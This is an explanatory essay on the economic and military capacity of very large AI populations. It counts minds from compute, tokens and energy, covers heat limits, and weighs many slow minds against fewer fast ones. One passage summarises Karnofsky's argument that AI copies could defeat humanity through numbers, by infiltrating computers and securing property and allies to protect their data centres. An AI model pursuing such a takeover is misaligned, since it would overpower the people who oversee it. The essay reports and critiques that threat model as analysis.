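# Economic and military power with very large populations of AI minds

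## What the question is and which quantities answer it

If AI systems become able to do the work of skilled people, the number of skilled workers will depend on how many computers exist to run the software, rather than on births and schooling. Researchers in economics and AI forecasting have tried to work out what this would mean for science, industry and war, with populations of millions to trillions of software workers. Here, an "AI mind" means one running copy of such a system, whether or not it is conscious.

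In a 2024 podcast from 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman described a society with 50 trillion human brains' worth of AI minds for every living person, along with robots of many sizes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can do.) He concluded that this society's cognitive, industrial and military capabilities would be "just very, very, very, very large" compared with today's. The 50 trillion figure requires energy from beyond the Earth. With only the sunlight that reaches Earth, his figure is 50,000 per person. He thought it more likely than not that a transition of this broad kind would begin within 20 years.

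The conclusion is hard to dispute at 50 trillion AI minds per person, but it isn't very useful, because almost anything multiplied by that number is enormous. A better test is whether the reasoning holds for the much smaller populations that would come first, and whether having many minds actually leads to more goods and weapons.

### How copyable labour differs from human labour

An employer who wants a thousand more engineers today must hire them from a population that grows by about 1% a year, whereas an employer using AI minds can buy or rent more chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman priced the H100, an Nvidia chip whose arithmetic speed he considers close to the human brain's, at about $30,000. A professional paid $100 an hour earns that in 300 hours. Power and a building add to the cost, and Shulman expected a rush to expand production to raise the chip's price.

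An AI mind can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 2,000 for a full-time employee, and it spends no years growing up or retired. Training it takes a great deal of time and money, but the developer only has to do it once, whereas parents and schools must raise and teach each person separately. Each further copy costs only the computing needed to run it.

The stock of AI minds can grow as fast as companies build chips, and faster if the software improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing capacity available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that efficiency gains let a given amount of capacity run about ten times as many copies of equal ability a year later. Together the two trends would support 25-fold annual growth in the AI "population", while the human research workforce grows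 by at most 4% a year. The factor of ten rests mainly on a roughly 500-fold fall, in under three years, in the price of reaching a given score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. That price doesn't measure what it would cost to have an AI do a human colleague's work, so the 25-fold figure is better read as a sign of how fast the AI population could grow than as a forecast of the number of workers.

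### Where the idea came from

The economist Robin Hanson approached the question through brain emulations, software that reproduces a particular human brain from a detailed scan. An emulation would start with a person's skills, and its owner could copy it. Hanson could therefore ask ordinary economic questions about wages and growth in a world where factories produce labour, and he built a growth model to answer them. Shulman also wrote about emulations in the paper *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*.

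Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, argues that trained AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Earlier writers, including Nick Bostrom, had stressed AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He was concerned about AI that turns against humanity, but the estimate also applies if the copies obey their owners.

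Shulman's interview added robots and energy, and others have since written about the industrial side, including Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. These estimates are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than the number of names would suggest. Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite, and he thanked Shulman for discussion.

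### Compute, brains, workers and doubling times

Compute is computing capacity, usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second. Developers spend compute on training, which gives a system its abilities, and on inference, which is running the trained system. AI minds exist only where inference is happening. The same chips can often do both, so Karnofsky could work out how many copies of a system its training computer could run after training.

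A human-brain equivalent is the compute assumed to match one human brain. Researchers often put it at 10^15 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate of the compute behind everything a person learns by adulthood, which MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, is about 10^24 operations, or 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The unit measures only hardware, so a chip of that speed counts as one human-brain equivalent even if its software does no useful work. Converting brain equivalents into AI minds also requires an assumption about how much compute the software needs to do skilled work, which could be far above or below 10^15 FLOP/s.

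A worker-equivalent is instead defined by results, as the AI work that replaces one person working about 2,000 hours a year. An AI mind that thinks at human speed and never stops supplies 8,760 / 2,000, or about 4.4, worker-equivalents if it has useful work to do in every hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar unit for science, the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution.

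Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or an economy, takes to double in size. With a doubling time T, a stock grows over a period t by a factor of 2^(t/T). Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, put the present doubling time of the world economy at 15 years. Binder argues from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, while Shulman thinks a few months or less is possible. In one year, an economy with a one-year doubling time doubles once, while an economy with a one-month doubling time doubles twelve times and becomes 4,096 times as large. A country that starts a year late would therefore face a rival twice its size if the doubling time is a year, but may never catch up if it is a month.

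### Cognitive, industrial and military capacity

Shulman's conclusion covers three kinds of capacity. Cognitive capacity is the amount of skilled mental work a society can do in a year. Industrial capacity is the amount of physical goods and energy it can produce. Military capacity is what it can destroy, defend or impose on a particular opponent.

More thinking does not automatically produce more goods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of human computers, people whose job was to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as they did, but the value of that work has not grown to billions of times their wages, because the other inputs it is combined with did not grow as fast. AI minds would cover far more tasks, which weakens the comparison, but building a factory would still take physical work as well as a design. For this reason, MacAskill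 and Moorhouse treat the growth of AI ability, of technology and of industry as separate "explosions". They expect quick progress in mathematics and slower progress where researchers must wait for drug trials or build expensive equipment. They still think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, because fast progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others, and because plentiful mental work would get more out of each experiment.

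Producing more goods, such as houses and medicines, also does not automatically give a country military power. A country that wants weapons has to design them, convert factories to make them, move them into place and command them, all against an opponent who responds. Some military uses of AI do not need industry. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay lists infiltrating computer systems among the things a large AI population could do without factories of its own. But the minds run in data centres, and an enemy can attack a data centre or cut its power. Karnofsky raises this objection himself and answers that AI systems could find property and allies to protect them. That may be so, but it implies that even a hundred million AI researchers would need protection before they could serve as a military force.

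### What AI systems and robots could do in late 2026

No AI system yet does the whole job of skilled people across most occupations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. Its latest results were published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress is strongest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues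 from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. METR estimated that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI. But Anthropic's staff used AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Paid freelance work gives a more direct comparison with human workers. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of real projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. By mid-2026, well under a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of 240 projects to that standard, a sixfold rise, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can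 now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even a perfect score would not settle how AI agents compare with human workers, because the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

Robots are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, but most of these do fixed, repetitive work. General-purpose robots are getting cheaper, and the best robot hands now match human dexterity, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports continuing problems with touch, durability and surroundings that differ from those in training. More than 60% of shipments of these robots in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports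 that a humanoid in one Chinese car-parts factory takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. China shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are 62,500.

So we are assuming that AI minds and robots will be able to replace skilled workers, which the figures above neither establish nor rule out. An estimate of their effects can be sound even if this happens late or never.

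### The steps of the estimate and the running case

An estimate of what such a population could do has to go through these steps in order:

1. Count the minds. This means dividing the available compute by what one mind needs, and checking that the power supply can carry the chips.
2. Allocate the compute. The same chips can run many minds at human speed, fewer at higher speed, or a smaller number of larger and more capable ones.
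3. Estimate how much the extra mental work adds to output while other inputs remain scarce.
4. Add robots, with their own prices, speeds and breakdowns.
5. Estimate how fast the machines can produce more machines.
6. Divide the machines between owners and countries. A billion minds under one government and a billion spread over fifty governments are the same count and very different worlds.
7. Convert each side's share into military power against the others.

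An error early in the chain usually carries through to the end. If the first step gives ten times too many minds, the later totals will tend to be too high as well. But where a scarce input such as electricity or factory space already limits output, ten times as many minds may make little difference.

The running case puts numbers on these steps. One country owns 20 million accelerators (chips built for AI work), each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, and uses all of them for inference. Its total compute C is therefore 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If one AI mind needs c = 10^15 FLOP/s, and the chips have enough memory to hold the software, then:

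Number of minds: C / c = 20 million

Worker-equivalents: 20 million × 8,760 / 2,000 ≈ 88 million

These are assumptions made for the arithmetic, not a count of what any country has. Assuming that every chip runs inference, for instance, is generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that the best split between training and inference is about even, which would halve both results.

Twenty million minds is a small number by the standards of this literature. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are more than ten times as many, and at the rate Shulman used as an illustration, 10 million H100s a year, the world would add 20 million chips in two years. Twenty million is also only 0.25% of the world's 8 billion human brains. If these minds are to change the balance between countries, it will have to be because of how many hours they work, how skilled they are, how fast their number grows,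 or because one country owns them all.

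## Counting the AI minds that chips and energy can support

The running case has 20 million AI minds because it assumes that each one needs 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody has built such a mind, and published estimates of what it would need differ by a factor of ten thousand. Researchers know the other input, the amount of compute, to within a factor of about two. A second method ignores chips and divides the available power by the power one mind uses. The chip count suits the first years after such AI arrives, when its owners are limited to existing hardware. The energy count gives an upper limit for a much later economy that has built about as many machines as the planet can support.

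### Dividing compute by what one mind needs

*Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor's project for a 2024 course on AI governance, makes the first kind of count. It tries several values for the divisor, the compute that one mind needs, and its results for the first human-level systems range from the equivalent of tens of thousands of human professionals to hundreds of millions. The low end would be like adding the professionals of one mid-sized city to the economy, while a hundred million would be more like doubling the US full-time workforce, which was 135 million in 2024.

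The usual divisor, the computing power needed for one mind, comes from neuroscience. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each crossing, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

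At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the running case's 20 million chips, which provide 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would support 2 billion minds, or about 8.8 billion worker-equivalents, which is more than the number of people alive. At the high end, they would support 200,000 minds, or about 880,000 worker-equivalents, which is less than half the staff of the world's largest employer. The results differ this much because nobody has measured how much computing power each mind would need.

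Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay estimates the number of AI minds from training compute instead of counting chips. He assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The same number of operations would therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The owner could instead run 300 million copies for a year or 30 million copies for ten years. A computer that performs 10^30 operations in a year runs at about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, only 1.6 times as fast as the one in the running case. The rest of the difference between his several hundred million minds and the running case's 20 million comes from his assumption that each copy needs a tenth as much compute.

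That divisor is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and Karnofsky chose it to fit a world where such AI arrives early, around 2036. His result also depends on the figure of 10^30 operations for training, because the less computation a system takes to train, the fewer copies its training computer can run. If a developer trained a human-level system with 10^27 operations, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies for a year.

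A developer can also use chips outside its own training computer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A company with the only human-level AI could earn more from a rented chip than any other customer could, so it could bid for the rest of the world's AI compute as existing contracts ran out.

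### Counting by tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words that average about three-quarters of a word each. Epoch AI used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run in September 2025. The calculation went as follows:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, and these performed about 10^25 operations a day.
2. GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That allows 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures for ChatGPT pointed to about 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.
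3. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives about 80 million workers.
4. That treats a GPT-5 token as worth a human one, so Epoch also looked at METR's software tasks. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

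Epoch combined the two routes into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch also divided OpenAI's compute by the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives only about 100,000 workers. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The thinking-speed route alone does give a factor of 500. A person's 240,000 tokens in eight hours are about 8 tokens a second. At 250 billion operations per token, near the middle of Epoch's range, producing them takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of 10^15. Epoch's 7 million work eight hours a day, while the 100,000 work around the clock, so on equal hours the gap is closer to a factor of 20.

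Even a 20-fold difference between the two methods needs explaining. The token method counts the compute an existing model uses for a piece of work, while the brain method counts everything a brain does, including seeing, keeping its balance and running a body. GPT-5 is also much smaller than a brain. Epoch thinks it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token, whereas a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. If a system of about GPT-5's size can learn to do whole jobs, the larger, token-based count of workers is right. But GPT-5's size may be part of the reason it could not do whole jobs. In that case, systems that can will need more compute per token or more tokens per task, and the number of workers will fall back towards the brain-based figure.

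Epoch's count of 7 million digital workers covers only tasks that the models could already do. They failed at many others however much compute they used, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. Epoch also did not expect 7 million workers to transform the economy, since the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. But it noted that the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people. Seven million digital workers who could do AI research would be a very large addition to that field.

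Milkweed's *Compute as People* reached a similar estimate from prices. On METR's tasks, about $80 of model use did work that takes a person 13 hours. That is roughly $6 per hour of human work, about half the hourly price of renting an H100, so Milkweed concluded that one H100 can do the work of two experts on tasks that models already solve. At the end of 2024, the world had about 4 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia, enough for 8 million experts at any moment. Milkweed estimated this as about 1% of the world's billion human knowledge workers. But the chips also run at night and on weekends, so 8 million AI minds do as much work as about 35 million full-time workers, or 3.5% of the human knowledge workforce.

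Epoch's median comes to nearly five minds per H100, while Milkweed's estimate is two. These are close for this subject, but both rely on the same METR tasks, so a bias in those tasks would affect both.

The divisors give these results for the running case. The Epoch row uses Epoch's median of 7 million, which implies about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each running mind.

| FLOP/s per mind | Source of the divisor | Minds | Worker-equivalents |
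|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 2 billion | 8.8 billion |
| 5 × 10^13 | Epoch AI's token count | 400 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10^14 | Karnofsky | 200 million | 880 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 20 million | 88 million |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 200,000 | 880,000 |

All of these rows use a speed of 10^15 operations per second for each chip, but real chips run language models more slowly than that. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on the 8-bit numbers that developers now use for inference, but Epoch assumes that inference achieves only 5% to 30% of the peak. Chips often fall short because they have to wait for data from their memory. Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100 equivalent. If 20 million H100s ran at that speed, every count in the table would be about a quarter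 as large, and the central one would be 5 million minds.

Memory also affects how the minds can be arranged. Shulman said in the 80,000 Hours interview that an H100 has less memory than a brain, so a model the size of a brain won't fit on one chip. He suggested spreading it over, say, 1,000 chips and having them run it thousands of times as often as a brain would. This still averages about one brain per chip, but someone with only one H100 would not have a mind, and other small owners might not either.

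### How many AI chips the world has

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100 equivalents on 31 March 2026. This fits the estimate in Epoch AI's article on the frontier developers that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were working. Chips seem to take around three months to enter service after they are sold.

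The total comes mostly from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Direct observation covers much less of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and building permits, included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of it. H100 equivalents also measure theoretical peak speed, so a chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two even if slow memory keeps it from doing twice the work.

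The running case's 20 million chips therefore roughly equal the whole world's stock in spring 2026. The case assumes that they are all in one country, run only inference, and work at half their peak speed. At the speeds Epoch assumes, the world's actual stock would have supported about 5 million minds by the brain-based count and about 100 million by the token count.

Those numbers are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The same page reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that pace held after March, the world had nearly 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of November 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of chips.

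The number of minds that chips can support could grow faster than the number of operations they can perform. Epoch's index of how well hardware runs AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The world's capacity on that index grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the index is right, newer chips are getting closer to their peak speeds in practice, and a count based on peak speed will understate how quickly the possible population is growing.

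### How many minds people would want to run

Chips limit how many AI minds could run at once, but the number that actually run also depends on demand. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates the number from both demand and supply. The demand approach forecasts how many people or firms will adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, tutors and office workers. The supply approach projects the world's AI compute and assumes that a small part of it runs digital minds.

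| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand approach, median | 4.8 million | 250 million |
| Demand approach, 97.5th percentile | 2.3 billion | 20 billion |
| Supply approach, moderate growth, 0.01% of compute | 44 million | 530 million |
| Supply approach, optimistic growth, 0.1% of compute | 510 million | 14 billion |

Shiller says there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, but expects a 95% interval to span several orders of magnitude. The supply figures depend heavily on the benchmark Shiller used, Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If each mind needed a hundred times as much compute, the figures would fall a hundredfold, although the shares of compute allotted to digital minds are so small that larger shares could offset this.

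Shiller's report, however, counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five outward traits, including stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, so its forecast is not a count of AI workers. Shiller chose these traits because they might lead people to treat the system as deserving moral consideration. The count might leave out a highly capable engineering program that lacks stable goals or a personality, even though it would include a much less intelligent companion that has a personality. Most digital minds in the median forecast are companions, personal secretaries and characters in games, and many of these are idle nearly all the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so only about 9 million out of 250 million would be running at any moment.

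The forecast is still useful for its conclusion that compute is unlikely to be the main limit. The human population limits the number of virtual friends, because each person has only so many hours to talk to them. Office work and research are not limited in this way. For this reason, AI office workers and the inhabitants of large simulations dominate Shiller's average forecast, which a few very large outcomes pull upwards, but they matter little in the median forecast. A government or company that wanted a billion AI researchers would run short of chips and power long before it ran out of questions for them to study.

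### Dividing energy by watts per mind

Shulman's 50,000 minds per person come from the second kind of count. In the 80,000 Hours interview he started with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10^17 watts, and supposed that people harvest 5% to 10% of it. The sum for the lower share is:

Harvested power: 5% of 2 × 10^17 W = 10^16 W

Power per person: 10^16 W / 8 billion ≈ 1.25 million W

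Shulman rounds this to a megawatt per person, several hundred times what people use now. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, one megawatt can power 50,000 brain equivalents or 10,000 human-sized robots.

His two numbers are alternative uses of the same megawatt, so adding them together would count the power twice. An even split would support 25,000 minds and 5,000 robots, leaving nothing for smelting metal, growing food or heating a house. The 100 watts allowed for each robot is also low for hard physical work, because it is a human body's average use over a day that includes sleep.

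Shulman then priced the 50,000 minds at $100 an hour, which he treats as a low estimate for highly skilled work, and got more than $50 billion a year for every person on Earth. The exact product is a little lower:

50,000 × 8,760 hours × $100 ≈ $44 billion

Shulman rounded one mind's $876,000 a year up to nearly a million, but the rounding matters far less than the choice of wage. At $44 billion for each of 8 billion people, the total is about three million times the world's yearly output. Skilled people earn $100 an hour because they are scarce, and no one would pay that for the last of 400 trillion experts. Shulman does say that he is using today's prices, so the result is what it would cost to hire that much human labour now, if it existed. It doesn't show how rich anyone would be.

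The assumption of 20 watts per mind matters much more. The human brain runs on that much power, but no chip comes close to 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 watts. The H100 draws up to 700 watts at a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so today's hardware needs very roughly 400 watts for 10^15. At that rate, one megawatt per person would support 2,500 minds per person, which is a twentieth of Shulman's number but still 20 trillion minds worldwide.

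Even the figure of 400 watts omits most of the power a data centre uses. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed over 10 gigawatts. This is about 700 watts per H100 equivalent for the chips alone. Epoch AI notes that servers and cooling typically bring a data centre's total draw to about twice that of its chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If these chips also achieve only 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 4.6 kilowatts, and a megawatt supports about 200 such minds.

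The token count implies that a megawatt can support many more minds. The 480,000 chips that OpenAI used for inference would draw about 540 megawatts. Epoch's 7 million digital workers amount to 2.3 million minds running at once, so each mind takes about 230 watts, and a megawatt supports over 4,000. If Epoch's median is right, GPT-5 used about twelve times as much power as a human brain on the tasks it could do. Epoch's interval is wide, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5 watts to 4 kilowatts per mind.

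A direct measurement would be better than this chain of assumptions, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, now has a benchmark that comes close to one. It measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt, at speeds users would accept. A coding agent falls well short of a skilled worker, but the benchmark would at least establish how many watts a known piece of work requires.

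Shulman's energy budget is also far beyond what people could build soon. The world's power stations now produce about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If all that electricity went to AI at 400 watts per mind, it would support about 9 billion minds, roughly one for each living person. The running case, with 20 million chips at OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts each, would need 22 gigawatts. That is well under 1% of the world's electricity, but it is the output of about 22 large nuclear reactors, and all of it would have to be in one country.

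Sunlight is harder to collect than "5% to 10%" suggests. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, about 185 watts reach each square metre of the Earth's surface. Panels that are 22% efficient turn this into about 40 watts, so generating 10^16 watts would take 250 million square kilometres of them. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Shulman did specify very efficient panels, but even panels twice as efficient would have to cover an area equal to more than four-fifths of that land.

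Covering 1% of the land with ordinary solar panels seems a more reasonable aim. It would yield about 6 × 10^13 watts, or 7.5 kilowatts per person. At 400 watts per mind, that would support 19 minds per person, or 150 billion in total. At the brain's 20 watts, it would support 375 per person. Both figures are far below 50,000, but 150 billion full-time experts would still outnumber the world's human workers by about forty to one.

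### The limit set by waste heat

Shulman's other route to 10^16 watts is to use a different energy source, such as nuclear fusion, up to the amount the Earth can sustain. Nearly all the power a computer or robot draws ends up as heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. The 80,000 Hours page calls this the hardest limit to engineer around.

The size of the problem follows from the Earth's surface area, about 5.1 × 10^14 square metres:

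10^16 W / (5.1 × 10^14 m²) ≈ 20 W per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre, so the nuclear heat would have about five times the effect of doubled CO2 for as long as the machines ran. Climate scientists' central estimate for a doubling is about 3°C of warming. Multiplying by five gives 15°C. Linear extrapolation isn't reliable that far, but with warming anywhere near that level the Earth could not support most of its present population, so ten quadrillion watts of nuclear power is more than it can sustain.

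If governments instead accepted as much extra heat as one doubling of CO2 would cause, which is already a great deal, the budget would be about 2 × 10^15 watts, or 250 kilowatts per person. That would support about 600 minds per person at 400 watts each, or 12,500 at the brain's 20 watts. Better chips help as much as new power stations do, because halving the watts per mind doubles the number of minds that a fixed amount of heat allows.

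Solar panels on the ground add little to the planet's total heat, because most of the energy they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel over dark ground or open sea absorbs light that the surface would have absorbed, and part of that energy travels as electricity to a data centre, where it turns to heat. Moving heat on such a scale could still alter the weather in both places.

Solar power is cheapest in deserts, but pale sand reflects perhaps a third of the light that falls on it, and a panel reflects much less. In a bright desert, the extra heat absorbed can be about as large as the electricity the panel produces, so a solar farm there may warm the planet about as much as a nuclear plant of the same output. Generating Shulman's 10^16 watts with panels floating on the sea would cause less warming, because the sea is already dark, but the panels would shade an area of ocean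 larger than all the continents combined. Beaming power down from satellites has no such advantage, because it brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

### Beyond the Earth

Computers could also run in space. The 80,000 Hours page gives the example of billions of AI researchers on chips in orbit, who would send drug designs back to Earth while their waste heat stayed in space. Cooling the chips would take large radiators, but not impossibly large ones. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a megawatt needs about 1,100 square metres of panel. The solar panels to supply that megawatt would take up more than twice that area.

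Shulman puts the solar energy and cooling capacity of the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's. Multiplying his 50,000 minds per person by a million gives 50 billion per person, and by a billion gives 50 trillion, his final figure. For 8 billion people, that is 4 × 10^23 minds. At 20 watts each, they would use 8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. With chips no better than today's, at 400 watts per mind, the same power would run 2.5 trillion minds per person.

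The 50 trillion figure is physically possible, but it requires brain-like efficiency and an industry that can take apart asteroids or planets for material. How soon an economy could build that depends on how fast it can grow. The machines would also be far apart. Light takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so minds on opposite sides of the Sun could exchange finished work but could not converse in real time.

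## Dividing the compute between number, speed, size and kind of work

All 20 million AI minds in the running case think at human speed, but the owner of the chips could choose differently. Write N for the number of minds, s for their speed as a multiple of a person's, and c for the compute one mind needs at human speed. Then:

N × s × c = C = 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

The same chips could run 20 million minds at human speed, 200,000 at 100 times human speed, or 200,000 at human speed that each use 100 times as much compute. For some kinds of work, a smaller population would get more done. The owner also has to decide how many chips to hold back for training and experiments, and what work to give the minds.

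### Many slow minds or fewer fast ones

Having many minds is most useful for work that can be split into separate pieces. Twenty million minds can advise 20 million customers at once, and a customer who reads at human speed gains little from an adviser who thinks 100 times faster. Speed is more useful when each step depends on the one before, as in following a long argument.

Amdahl's law, from computer science, shows how much such steps limit a large workforce. If N workers can split a share p of a job, and the rest must happen in order, they finish the job 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one worker would. When 5% of a job has to happen in order, even 20 million minds can't finish it more than 20 times as fast as one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes problems that can't be split at all, with examples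 from physical simulation and sequential decision-making.

Some hard thinking can be done in parallel, though. *Parason* (2026) presents a way of training language models to reason in parallel branches, which shortened the main chain of reasoning by 8,800 tokens on easy problems and 21,300 on hard ones. Hard problems need more tokens overall, so the share that can run in parallel may be no larger for them.

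Research mixes both kinds of work. Economists usually assume that its output rises with the number of parallel researchers to some power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers produce 10 times as much. Making the same researchers 100 times faster could produce up to 100 times as much, because each year would give them a century of thinking. For the running case, counting one human-speed researcher's output as 1:

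20 million minds at human speed: (2 × 10^7)^0.5 ≈ 4,500

200,000 minds at 100 times human speed: 100 × (2 × 10^5)^0.5 ≈ 45,000

The fast minds do ten times as much research as the slow ones on the same chips if they never have to wait. But suppose 10% of a project's time at human speed goes on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. Thinking 100 times faster then speeds up the project by a factor of only 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9, and the 200,000 fast minds do slightly less research than the 20 million slow ones.

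| λ | Gain from 100 times as many minds | Advantage of 200,000 fast minds over 20 million slow ones, without waiting | Waiting time that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | None | None |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 31% |

Waiting takes up far more than 9% of the time in drug development, so extra speed would add little there. Even mathematics involves some waiting. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), AI agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and a full rebuild of the library took more than 30 minutes. For a mind running at 100 times human speed, that would be like waiting more than 50 hours. Its chips could run other minds in the meantime, so the owner would lose time but little compute.

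Running minds at high speed also takes more chips than the formula implies. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory for each step of output, and it can use one reading for many copies at once. When an owner runs a few copies very fast, each reading serves fewer copies, so 20 million chips would probably support fewer than 200,000 minds at 100 times human speed.

### Where the exponent comes from

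The exponent λ comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its central equation as:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. Economists call the effect of λ "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

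Historical trends can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ by itself. If technology grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures in which the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them both roughly triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1. That fits λ = β = 0.5 and λ = β = 1 equally well. The running case's λ of 0.5 is therefore an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

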